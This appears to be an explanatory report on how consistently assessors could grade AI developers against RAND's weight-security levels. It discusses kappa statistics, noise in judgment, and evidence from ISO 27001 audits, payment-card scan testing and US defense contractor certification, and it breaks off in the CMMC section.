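# Inter-assessor reliability in judging RAND's recommendations for securing AI model weights

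## What must an assessor decide when grading RAND's weight-security levels?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American policy research organization, described five levels of protection against weight theft and listed the measures a developer would need for each. Some measures are as detailed as an engineering specification, while others are closer to general advice. An assessor grading a developer against them must decide much that RAND left open, and a second assessor may decide differently.

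Stealing weights is attractive because the thief avoids the cost of training the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). To run a stolen model, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which RAND considers harder to keep secret than the weights. The thief also escapes the restrictions and monitoring that the developer applies to customers. If the model can give real help with a cyberattack, for example, the theft endangers the public as well as the developer's business. The levels do not apply to models whose developers publish the weights.

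### Five levels and five classes of attacker

RAND pairs each security level (SL1 to SL5) with a class of attacker and describes each class by the people, time and money devoted to a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
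| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with significant access |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

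RAND hedges its definitions of the security levels, especially SL5. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them. An SL5 system need only be one that "could plausibly be claimed to" do so, and RAND judged in 2024 that even this standard could not be met without help from the national security community.

To decide which security measures belong in each level, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, compiled 38 ways of attacking weights and estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each. They generally placed a measure in the lowest level whose attackers had more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding with the attack it counters. They then adjusted the lists after further rounds of consultation, compromising where the experts' advice conflicted. The resulting benchmark for each level lists the measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum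 for that level.

Chapter 6 of the RAND report gives every measure a short label in a table, and Appendix B describes most of them more fully. A grade can depend on that added detail. For example, nobody could grade the SL3 measure "General increased capacity (compared with SL2)" from its label alone, but RAND explains in the appendix that the security team needs at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the organization's headcount, whichever is larger. For another SL3 measure, "Frequent compromise assessment", the appendix only repeats the label.

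From SL2 upward, the first entry in every benchmark requires the organization to have implemented all controls of the levels below. An SL3 verdict therefore depends on more than 100 labeled measures, some as modest as a screen lock after a short period of inactivity. On a literal reading, a developer with armed guards and a completely isolated network misses SL5 if its office computers don't lock when idle.

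### A yardstick that RAND did not offer as a standard

RAND warned against literal readings of this kind. Its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and they should inform security teams' decisions, not replace them. RAND says it borrows security measures from CMMC, the US Defense Department's certification scheme for contractors, but not the assessment process. It also accepts that an organization may depart from a benchmark while "achieving similar goals in a slightly different way". Yet RAND's conclusion says the levels allow organizations to "concretely assess whether they roughly meet the threshold", so both strict and lenient assessors can find support in the text.

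The case for fixed levels is that general security frameworks increasingly let each organization define its own requirements, which RAND observed can lead to "wildly different conceptions" of robust security. RAND considered this a problem for AI developers because their losses could fall on the rest of society, though it may be acceptable for a firm that risks only its own money. Several developers had by then published safety policies that called for stronger security for stronger models, but the policies lacked concrete plans for the security measures.

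*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) uses RAND's term and goal in a data center standard aimed at the top level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scheme to research know-how, again with five cumulative levels, and RAND describes that framework too as "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse risks in that version to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors. These are largely the attackers that SL3 addresses, so an assessor of "2+" would have to decide how much of SL3 it includes. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows the company to pass if it can "otherwise assess that the level of security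 applied is adequate", for instance because it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities.

CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, describes the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as a voluntary tool that developers can use to comply with the European Union's AI Act. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew chiefly on the Code's Safety and Security chapter for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer. An early version of the template required security of "at least RAND SL3".

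It is less clear who would do the grading. That early version made independent verification compulsory for high-stakes decisions, but by August 2025 METR (2025) had softened this to external assessment that "may inform decisions". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's overview of published policies from twelve developers, reports that three of the policies state an intention to explore accountability mechanisms such as oversight by third parties or boards. Anthropic made a firmer commitment in April 2026, when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, can now request external review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Such a review covers the risk report and is not an audit against RAND's measures.

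### One measure, four decisions

The sentence "this developer meets SL3" can mean either that the system would likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders or that the developer has implemented the SL3 benchmark. Nobody can observe the first directly, although simulated attacks give partial evidence. An assessor will therefore mostly grade security measures, and for each one must decide what is in scope, which evidence counts, what the benchmark's wording requires and how much is enough.

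Software updates are a useful example because RAND gives figures for them. At SL3, a developer must keep all software "aggressively up to date". Appendix B gives example deadlines of two days for critical security updates on personal devices and seven days on production systems. A device that misses its deadline loses access. The developer uses patch management tools to make sure it hasn't missed any updates, and the policy also covers firmware and microcode, the low-level code that runs inside hardware.

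The assessor must first decide which systems a recommendation covers. RAND considers five environments in which weights need protection, including on-premises deployment, where a separate organization runs the model. It is not obvious whether "all software" includes software on that organization's servers or on a test cluster that never holds weights. "Personal devices" could mean company-issued laptops or employees' own phones. If one assessor looks only at machines with access to the weights and another looks at the whole corporate network, their grades may differ even if they agree about every machine they both examine.

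An assessor must also decide what evidence to accept. The developer might offer a written policy, an export from its patch management tool, or a demonstration that an outdated laptop cannot connect. The policy proves little about practice, and the demonstration covers one machine on one day. RAND does not specify which of these an assessor needs, or how many months of records to inspect. Access to evidence will also vary. At SL3, RAND wants most employees to know nothing about the developer's honeypots, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. At SL4, it wants developers to treat details of the weight-security system as sensitive. An assessor who works from interviews and redacted documents may therefore not see evidence that a colleague with full access would grade.

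After gathering the evidence, the assessor has to interpret the wording. The deadlines of two and seven days follow an "e.g.", so one assessor may treat them as requirements while another treats them as illustrations and accepts a reliable three-day routine. The entry does not define "critical". Elsewhere RAND mentions a common convention that counts a vulnerability as critical if it scores 9 or higher on a standard severity scale, but it does not tie the update deadlines to that convention. It is also unclear when the SL3 deadlines start, because RAND counts from the release of the update at SL1 but gives only a number of days at SL3. The SL3 examples omit security updates that are not critical, so an assessor must remember that the levels are cumulative to see that SL2's example deadlines of 7 and 21 days still apply to them.

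Even a numerical requirement can be open to interpretation. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported that it had completed a set of model evaluations three days after a three-month interval ended. The company said its definition of the interval was ambiguous, then clarified it and extended the interval to six months.

Finally, the assessor must decide how much compliance is enough. Suppose a developer has 2,000 machines in scope and 40 of them, or 2 percent, received a critical update one day late. RAND wants tools that ensure "no update has been missed", which suggests a failing grade. But if the 40 machines lost access until they were updated, an assessor could reasonably conclude that the policy worked as RAND intended. The assessor could also choose "partly met", but RAND gives no rule for that grade. If the developer argues that the late machines could safely wait because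 they sat behind an additional barrier, the assessor must decide whether the developer achieved similar goals by different means or simply missed a deadline.

Tighter wording could settle much of the disagreement about what a measure means and how much compliance is enough, but differences in access and sampling would remain. Suppose both assessors adopt the strictest reading, on which a single late machine means "not met", and each checks a random sample of 25 of the 2,000 machines. Each sample has about a 60 percent chance of missing all 40 late machines, so the assessors would return opposite grades about 48 percent of the time. With samples of 100 machines each, they would still do so about 22 percent of the time.

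### Reliability and validity

Inter-assessor reliability is the degree to which different assessors give the same grades to the same facts, as measured by statistics such as Cohen's kappa. Validity is the degree to which a grade reflects the actual security. High reliability does not guarantee validity. Two assessors who rely on the export from the patch management tool will probably agree, but if the tool covers only the machines that the IT department has enrolled, both will overlook a forgotten research server. RAND notes that attackers can steal the weights from an additional, less secure copy even when the rest of the system is well defended, so a shared oversight like this could make the agreed grade worthless.

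A system that meets the benchmark for a level may also not meet the level's definition, because RAND estimated which measures would stop which attackers, and its experts disagreed more about this at the higher levels. Two assessors could therefore give identical grades on every measure up to SL4 without establishing that the system would hold against a foreign intelligence service. Poor reliability is still a problem, however good the benchmark is. If two assessors apply the same criteria to the same evidence and disagree about whether a developer has implemented the SL3 list, at least one of them is wrong, and a reader who sees only one verdict cannot tell whether it is correct.

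## How is agreement between assessors measured?

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of measures on which two assessors give the same grade. It is easy to compute, but it can be high even when the assessors exercise no judgment. If each of them marked 90 percent of measures "met" at random, they would agree 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

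Take an invented case in which assessors A and B grade the same developer on 40 measures.

| | B: met | B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: met | 28 | 5 | 33 |
| A: not met | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 31 | 9 | 40 |

They agree on 32 of the 40 measures, or 80 percent. To estimate chance agreement, kappa keeps each assessor's overall pass rate and supposes that both hand out grades without looking at the evidence. A passes 82.5 percent of the measures and B passes 77.5 percent, so they would both say "met" on 63.9 percent of them (0.825 × 0.775) and both say "not met" on 3.9 percent (0.175 × 0.225). Expected agreement is therefore about 68 percent. The formula is

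kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

which gives (0.800 − 0.679) / (1 − 0.679), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would give, and a negative value means less. A and B achieved a little over a third of the improvement on chance that was open to them.

In a 2012 tutorial for health researchers, McHugh points out that kappa's chance model assumes assessors guess on every item, which trained people rarely do. She recommends computing both percent agreement and kappa, since percent agreement may overstate real agreement and kappa may understate it.

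Kappa values are often given a label, such as "moderate" or "substantial". The usual labels come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, who called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". They introduced the labels to discuss one example, the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis, and described their divisions as "clearly arbitrary". A and B's kappa of 0.38 is "fair" on this scale, but McHugh considers anything below 0.60 inadequate.

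A kappa from 40 measures is also imprecise. With the standard error formula in McHugh's tutorial, the 95 percent confidence interval for A and B runs from about zero to 0.76, which includes every label up to "substantial". This calculation assumes that the 40 measures are independent draws from a larger pool, but measures in a security benchmark overlap, so the real uncertainty may well be greater.

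### Why kappa falls when nearly everything passes

Suppose A and B had again agreed on 80 percent of the measures, but the developer was weaker, so that both said "met" on 16 and "not met" on 16. Of the other eight, A alone said "met" on four and B alone said "met" on four. Expected agreement would drop to 50 percent and kappa would rise to 0.60. Suppose instead that the developer is much stronger. Both assessors say "met" on 38 measures, and each fails one measure that the other passes. They agree 95 percent of the time, but expected agreement is slightly higher, so kappa is −0.03.

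Real studies also find high agreement with a kappa near zero. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, but kappa was 0.00 because nearly every score was identical. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports 97 percent agreement for one item and a kappa of 0.027, using a version of kappa for more than two raters.

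*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes a dispute among statisticians over whether this is a defect. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the grades, as if the assessors had assigned every one at random. Helena Kraemer and her coauthors reply that high reliability is always hard to achieve when the subjects are nearly alike.

*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) uses the analogy of a scale with an error of half a kilogram, which can rank adults by weight but is useless for ranking newborn babies, because their weights differ much less. Percent agreement describes the error itself, which is the same in both cases, while kappa compares the error with the variation among the things graded. When a developer passes nearly everything, a low kappa mostly means that the assessors had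 few chances to show they could recognize a failure. A trial of RAND's benchmarks would therefore need cases with many unmet measures.

Other statistics calculate chance agreement differently. PABAK fixes expected agreement at 50 percent whatever the pass rate, and gives A and B 0.60. Gwet's coefficient, AC1, lowers expected agreement as the grades become more lopsided, and gives them 0.71. The same table of 40 grades can therefore yield 0.38, 0.60 or 0.71, and someone who wanted to make a scheme look reliable could report only the highest. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning by the statisticians Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and does not repair the original estimate.

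De Vet and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each grade, which is more useful to someone relying on a security assessment. When either A or B says "met", the other agrees 87.5 percent of the time. This is twice the number of joint "met" grades, divided by that figure plus all the disagreements, or 56 / (56 + 8). For "not met" it is 8 / (8 + 8), or 50 percent. If one of these assessors reports a gap in the developer's defenses, the other reports it only half the time, which a reader could not learn from the 80 percent or the 0.38.

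### Partial grades, larger panels and total scores

Many assessors will want a middle grade, "partly met". Ordinary kappa then counts a split between "met" and "partly met" the same as one between "met" and "not met". Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, allowed partial credit for smaller disagreements. Under the common quadratic weights, a one-step disagreement on a three-grade scale gets three quarters of the credit for full agreement, and a two-step disagreement gets none.

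Suppose A and B now agree on 24 measures as met, 4 as partly met and 4 as not met, and split the remaining eight 5 to 3 as before. If every split is between "met" and "partly met", ordinary kappa is 0.57 and weighted kappa is 0.77. If every split is between "met" and "not met", ordinary kappa is still 0.57 but weighted kappa falls to 0.39.

Weighted kappa's partial credit for near-misses can mislead when a verdict depends on the grades. The geospatial raters disagreed most at the boundary between two adjacent levels, and the paper treats these disagreements as minor because weighted kappa was 0.912. But if a developer must fully meet every measure, a one-step disagreement between "partly met" and "met" affects the verdict as much as a two-step one. Like unweighted kappa, weighted kappa can also be low despite close agreement when most grades are the same. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026),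 raters gave identical scores 78.6 percent of the time on one dimension and were never more than a point apart, yet weighted kappa was −0.11.

Cohen's kappa requires two assessors who have both graded every item. Krippendorff's alpha can be used with any number of assessors, with missing grades, and with grades that are categories, ranks or numbers. It would suit a panel in which a specialist in physical security skips the software measures. Like kappa, it falls when nearly all the grades are the same.

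An intraclass correlation fits better when assessors give numerical scores to several developers, such as the percentage of measures met. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between developers. If one assessor scores four developers at 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent and another scores them at 70, 80, 90 and 100, the "consistency" version of the statistic ignores the constant gap and gives a perfect 1, while the "absolute agreement" version gives 0.77. With a pass mark of 75 percent, the two assessors would reach opposite verdicts on the second developer, so any scheme with a fixed threshold needs the absolute agreement version. The statistic can describe the reliability of either one assessor's score or the average of several, and it is usually higher for the average.

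Total scores hide disagreements about individual measures, whichever statistic summarizes them. In the original case, A passed 33 measures and B passed 31, a difference of five percentage points. But A listed seven gaps and B listed nine, and only four appear on both lists. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a study of AI systems as judges, compared ways of adjudicating and also found that the totals agreed while individual rulings differed. A developer needs the individual rulings to know what to fix.

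### Strict assessors, disputed measures and bad days

None of these coefficients shows why two assessors differ. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, name three sources of unwanted variation in judgment. Level noise arises when one assessor is consistently stricter than another. Pattern noise arises when assessors differ on particular cases, such as when A is stricter on access controls and B on staff vetting. Occasion noise is variation within one person, who may grade the same evidence differently when tired or rushed. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book to radiation oncology, states that the square of total noise equals the sum of the squares of level noise and pattern noise, where pattern noise includes occasion noise.

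Level noise is the easiest kind to find because it shows in the assessors' overall pass rates. In data that Landis and Koch analyzed, two neurologists classified the same 149 patients in Winnipeg. One diagnosed certain multiple sclerosis in 84 patients and the other in 44. A and B seem to have much less level noise between them. If B were simply stricter than A, all eight of their disagreements should run in the same direction, but they split 5 to 3, so most of their disagreement must have another source.

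Separating lasting differences over particular measures from passing ones requires assessors to grade the same evidence twice. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) had no repeat gradings, so it could not determine how much of the unexplained variation in physicians' grades, about 82 percent of the total, was stable. Suppose A and B both regrade the 40 measures some weeks later, and each changes four grades. Two assessors with identical standards and that much inconsistency would be expected to disagree on about four measures. Passing variation could then account for roughly half of A and B's eight disagreements, and lasting differences for the rest. If they remember their earlier grades, the exercise will understate their inconsistency.

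Of the three sources, only lasting disagreement over particular measures suggests a problem with the wording. A larger panel gives stronger evidence. If ten assessors see the same file and split five to five on one measure but agree on its neighbors, the text of that measure is a plausible cause. If they split nine to one on many measures and the same person always dissents, that person is the likelier cause. The study of the patient admission checklist traced most of its weaker results to a single rater in this way. McHugh suggests laying out the grades with a column for each rater and a row for each item to show both patterns.

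Assessors may also disagree about a measure because they drew different samples, as in the example of the late software updates, which is why they need to see the same file. Or they may hold different views about what matters. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found that judges varied in how much weight they gave to the same characteristics of a paper, as well as in overall strictness. Clearer definitions would not remove differences in weighting unless they also specified the weights.

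Differences caused by vague wording can sometimes look like level noise too. A word such as "frequent" sets a standard without a threshold, and a cautious assessor may interpret every such word strictly. One check is to compare her grades on measures with vague wording to her grades on measures that contain a number. If she is stricter than her colleagues only on the vaguely worded measures, the wording probably allows her to be stricter.

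### How disagreement on measures carries into the verdict

Assessors A and B disagreed on a fifth of their grades, but if the developer must meet all 40 measures, both fail it and their verdicts match. A developer with many gaps will usually get the same verdict from everyone. If it misses five measures and an assessor has an independent 80 percent chance of noticing each gap, the chance of overlooking all five is about 1 in 3,000. Verdicts are more likely to differ for developers that meet every measure or come close.

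Suppose a developer meets all 40 measures, and two assessors each correctly pass each measure 98 percent of the time. Suppose also that all errors are independent, both within one assessor's work and between the two assessors. The assessors will agree on about 96 percent of single grades (0.98² + 0.02²). But each will pass the developer on all 40 measures only 45 percent of the time (0.98⁴⁰), and their overall verdicts will match only 51 percent of the time.

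| Measures, all truly met | One assessor passes the whole set | Verdicts match | Both correctly pass | Both wrongly fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 96% | 96% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 82% | 70% | 67% | 3% |
| 40 | 45% | 51% | 20% | 31% |
| 100 | 13% | 77% | 2% | 75% |

With 100 measures, roughly the number behind an SL3 verdict, the assessors' verdicts match more often than with 40. But nearly all the matches come from both assessors failing a developer that deserved to pass, so the higher agreement is not evidence of better assessment. An assessor would pass a deserving developer judged on 40 measures 95 percent of the time only if the error rate on single grades fell from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 780.

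The 51 percent figure relies on the strong assumption that errors are independent. An ambiguous sentence may mislead both assessors in the same way. If they make identical errors, their verdicts always match, but each still wrongly fails the developer 55 percent of the time. Errors may also cluster within one assessor's work. If 2 percent of assessments go wrong throughout and the rest contain no errors, each assessor passes the developer 98 percent of the time, and two assessors whose errors are independent of each other reach the same verdict 96 percent of the time. Real assessments probably fall between these extremes, so the 51 percent figure is an illustration and not a forecast.

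Where the errors fall also matters. Suppose 36 of the 40 measures are so clear that nobody misgrades them, but each assessor has only an 80 percent chance of passing each of the other four. The average is still 98 percent, and the verdicts still match only about 52 percent of the time. Clearer wording for those four measures could remove the whole problem, whereas errors scattered across all 40 would need a more general remedy.

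Another option is to relax the rule so that the developer can pass with up to two "not met" grades out of 40. Under the original assumptions, each assessor would then pass it 95 percent of the time, and their verdicts would match 91 percent of the time. A lenient reading of RAND's text would allow this. However, a developer with two real gaps could also pass, and a thief may need only one gap to steal the weights.

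## How consistent are commercial security certifications?

Commercial certification schemes often allow small failings. An organization can hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known international standard for managing information security, even if its audit report lists requirements the organization does not fully meet. Two auditors will therefore reach the same verdict only if they agree about which failings are small.

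### From application to certificate

ISO/IEC 27001 describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organization uses to find and treat its security risks. The organization first decides which parts of its business the system will cover. It assesses the risks there, chooses controls to treat them and compares its choice with the 93 controls listed in the annex of the standard's 2022 edition. It then writes a statement of applicability, listing which of the annex's controls it uses and why it leaves out the rest.

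Next, the organization hires a certification body, a company that sells audits and issues certificates. The auditors first review the documents, then return to check whether staff follow the system, mainly through interviews and samples of records. A certificate lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year in between. An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks the certification body against a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. It observes some audits but does not reassess the certified organizations.

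An auditor who finds an unmet requirement records a nonconformity. It is major if it impairs the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. The auditor can also record an observation when the organization meets a requirement but could improve. The organization must correct every major nonconformity before getting a certificate. For a minor nonconformity, it only needs a plan to correct it that the certification body accepts.

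The certificate's value depends heavily on its scope. An AI developer could certify the platform that serves its customers and leave out the research cluster where it trains its models. The certificate would be valid but would be weak evidence about the risk of weight theft. Two certified developers may also use different controls, because each wrote its own statement of applicability. RAND's lists fix the controls, but developers still have some choice of scope.

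### Major or minor?

Auditors look for two main signs of a major nonconformity, neither of which has a numerical threshold. One is significant doubt that the organization has effective control of a process. The other is a group of minor nonconformities about the same requirement or issue that together suggest a systemic failure.

Suppose an organization's policy is to close departing employees' accounts within a day. An auditor samples 25 former employees and finds that two still had open accounts a month after leaving. She could record a minor nonconformity because the process worked for the other 23. A colleague might ask who is responsible for closing accounts, get no clear answer and record a major nonconformity. A third auditor, who has already noticed that managers skipped two reviews of access rights, might judge that the two problems together amount to a systemic failure. All three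 could justify their grades using the definitions, but only the first auditor's grade would let the organization be certified with just a plan to fix the problem.

Auditors also have to adjust for circumstances. The standard applies to organizations of every size, and few auditors would expect a 20-person startup to have the same routines as an international bank, but each auditor decides how much less to expect. If a control has failed, the organization may point to another that serves the same purpose, and the auditor must judge whether the substitute is good enough.

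No published study appears to have had two ISO/IEC 27001 auditors independently grade the same organization, so nobody knows how often they would disagree. Such a study would be hard to run because audit reports are usually confidential and few organizations would pay for the same audit twice. If staff began fixing the problems the first auditor found before the second audit, the two auditors would also be grading different security practices.

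### How certification managers interpret the guidelines

Some evidence comes from ISO 9001, a quality management standard that uses the same system of certification bodies and auditors. In *Certification bodies’ interpretation and application of the ISO 19011 audit process guidelines*, Sepeng, Lourens and colleagues (2024) interviewed managers at three of the ten accredited certification bodies they had identified in South Africa. They asked how the managers interpreted ISO 19011, an international guide to auditing management systems, when writing procedures for their auditors.

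The managers broadly agreed about the audit process but interpreted some clauses differently, so they gave their auditors different instructions. ISO 19011 contains guidelines, not requirements, so a certification body can adopt some parts and ignore others. Most auditors work for several bodies and must follow the procedures of whichever one has hired them. The managers had all attended the same ISO 19011 training, and Sepeng and colleagues ask whether that training might be a source of the misinterpretation.

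Several practices the managers described could change a grade. Some auditors add requirements that are not in the standard. Some criteria are only checklists that repeat the ISO 9001 requirements and contain no technical questions. Auditors do not always verify that a procedure produces the right result, and a body that knows a client well sometimes skips its on-site review.

These interviews cannot show how often grades differ. The managers gave their impressions of an industry that includes their competitors, and nobody compared their auditors' decisions. The three who took part may also be unusual, since four of the other bodies could not get approval from managers abroad, two were not interested and one had no time. Certification bodies reportedly dispute that their audits are inconsistent in quality.

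### A shop with 35 planted flaws

Payment-card security has been easier to test. Merchants that take card payments must comply with the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which requires a quarterly scan by an approved vendor, whose software probes their systems from outside. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built a realistic online shop, planted 35 types of security flaw in it and ordered scans as an ordinary customer would.

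A scanner could in principle detect 29 of the flaws from outside, and the scheme's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those. They included expired encryption certificates, default passwords and login pages open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. The other six concerned stored data, such as card numbers in plain text, which an external scan cannot check.

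Rahaman and colleagues tested six services, four from the approved list and two from outside it. Two of the approved services, Scanners 1 and 4, used the same scanning infrastructure, so the test produced five separate sets of results. Each service first scanned the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers then fixed only what that service demanded and ordered another scan, to find the fewest repairs that would earn a certificate. They could restore the flaws before the next service's scan, which avoided the problem of a second auditor arriving after the repairs.

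| Service | On approved list | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left when certified | Of those left, detected but waived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 | 4 |

All six services certified a shop that still had serious flaws. Price was a poor indicator of rigor, since Scanner 1 charged $2,995 a year and Scanner 4 charged $495 for results from the same infrastructure. The two unapproved services left the most flaws, but Rahaman and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to show that unapproved services are worse.

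In the published results, every service detected the same seven flaws, none detected another seven, and they split on the remaining 15. Kappa for pairs of services, calculated from these results, ranges from 0.22 for Scanners 2 and 3 to 0.93 for Scanner 5 and the system shared by Scanners 1 and 4. Among the approved services with separate systems, the lowest value is 0.64. The services agreed on a wrong result for the seven flaws that none detected, which included both SQL injection points and the use of an unencrypted connection for sensitive information.

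The services also disagreed about how much a flaw mattered. Scanner 5 and the shared system detected the same flaws, with one exception. But Scanner 5 required the shop to close off its database from the internet, stop using a weak cipher and remove a page that disclosed server settings, while the shared system detected all three problems and did not require fixes. The scheme's scanning guide called for failing a shop with an exposed database. All six services detected the exposure, but only Scanners 2 and 5 failed the shop for it.

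Some of the waivers were legitimate. Every service that waived anything waived the same two flaws that the rules did not require merchants to fix. Excluding those two, Scanner 5 waived one mandatory repair, Scanner 3 waived two, and the shared system and Scanner 6 each waived five. Scanner 2 waived none, but it misinterpreted how the shop handled different currencies and reported an SQL injection flaw that did not exist. The researchers had to change the code to get their certificate.

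To see whether real shops had similar problems, Rahaman and colleagues wrote a less intrusive scanner and ran it on 1,203 websites that accepted card payments. They found that 86 percent had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. Because banks require a scan, the researchers assumed that most of the websites had passed one, but they did not confirm it. Some sites may have changed since their last scan, and some banks may not have checked the reports, so the 86 percent figure is not an error rate for the scanning services.

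### From scanners to human auditors

The scanning services ran automatically, and their results differed because the vendors had made different choices about which flaws to look for, how to look for them and which ones should block a certificate. Human auditors make similar choices, but their judgments can also vary from one day to the next through tiredness or haste.

On the other hand, human auditors can examine things that a scanner cannot. An on-site auditor could inspect the shop's database and find card numbers in plain text, or ask an administrator why the database was open to the internet. The payment-card scheme requires such audits mainly for large merchants. Rahaman and colleagues did not test these audits because doing so would have required the audit firms' cooperation. Auditors might have agreed more often than the scanners because they caught more of the flaws, or less often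 because they interviewed different people and inspected different records. The experiment therefore does not set an upper or lower limit on how much auditors disagree.

It does show that numerical thresholds are not enough to make grades uniform, because assessors must also detect the problem and apply the rule. The card scheme requires merchants to fix any flaw that scores 4.0 or higher on a standard severity scale from 0 to 10, yet the services still let flaws above this threshold pass. RAND's measures rarely have thresholds this clear.

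Scanners also cover only a small part of most security standards. The card scheme's most comprehensive self-assessment questionnaire has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could verify only 31 of them. Most of the rest concern company policies and the capabilities of applications. RAND's benchmarks also include many measures that software cannot grade from outside, such as staff vetting and physical guards.

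### Vague wording or a paying client?

In both schemes, the organization under assessment usually chooses and pays its assessor. An assessor who fails too many clients may lose them to a competitor. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a scanning vendor might earn more by being less strict. The managers in South Africa said that clients offer inducements to certification bodies and auditors, and that a relationship with a client can make it seem acceptable to certify a system that does not conform. They also said that certification bodies take on more work than they can handle in pursuit of profit.

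Vague wording can make grades too high or too low, but being paid by the client biases auditors toward a pass. If this bias affects every auditor equally, they may agree closely on passes that the client did not deserve, and a second auditor hired by the same client would not expose the problem. Researchers could detect this leniency by planting known flaws or by comparing the grades with those of an auditor paid by someone else.

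The two causes can reinforce each other. An auditor who wants to keep a client can record a doubtful case as minor and cite the ambiguous definition in defense. A clear rule makes this harder. Ambiguous wording does not explain why the four services passed the shop with an exposed database, because the scanning guide was explicit. They may have been trying to please a customer, or their engineers may simply have assigned the flaw too low a severity. Payment alone cannot explain why Scanner 2 demanded 21 repairs and Scanner 3 only three, since both competed in the same market.

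Auditors disagree even without a paying client. Simons (2016), in *An Exploratory Analysis of Quality Management Audit Findings*, asked 11 in-house auditors at a nuclear power station to rate the severity of the same findings, and the auditors did not all agree on any finding. To measure the effect of payment, researchers would need to keep the evidence fixed and vary only who pays the auditor, which neither the interviews nor the scanner test did.

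Certification bodies have several safeguards against leniency. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, they must manage threats to their impartiality and may not sell consultancy on management systems. The people who carry out an audit may not decide whether to grant the certificate. The South African managers also mentioned yearly evaluations and observers at audits.

According to Sepeng and colleagues, these safeguards do not always work. The managers reported that some bodies and auditors were not independent of the systems they audited, despite their commitments to impartiality. Not everyone saw a conflict of interest in helping a client build a system and then auditing it. The managers were also owners and lead auditors, responsible for both the audit results and approving the reports, so the review was not well separated from the audit. Sepeng and colleagues recommend regulation and a clear separation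 between auditing and consulting.

The payment-card scheme has a more direct safeguard. Its governing council approves scanning vendors only after they pass a test on deliberately flawed systems. The council told Rahaman and colleagues that it keeps changing these systems so that vendors cannot prepare for them. Even so, the four approved services in the experiment certified shops with between 7 and 18 flaws. The council also warns or removes vendors after feedback from their customers, but merchants have little reason to complain about a vendor that passes them too easily.

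## What do US defense contractor assessments show?

Unlike merchants, who have little reason to want a strict scan, the US Department of Defense has reason to want strict assessments of its contractors, because much of the information at risk is its own. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) also divides its criteria far more finely than RAND does. If detailed criteria were enough to make assessors agree, CMMC assessors should agree with each other.

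### Who assesses whom

For years, defense contractors simply declared that they met the Department of Defense's security requirements. In 2019, the department's Inspector General found that contractors did not implement these requirements consistently, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit agency. Also in 2019, the department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program, which it redesigned and then established by regulation (Department of Defense, 2024).

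CMMC has three levels, which are unrelated to RAND's five. Level 2 covers contractors that hold controlled unclassified information, such as engineering drawings for a military part. They must meet 110 requirements from SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Level 1 has 15 requirements, and Level 3 adds 24 to Level 2's 110.

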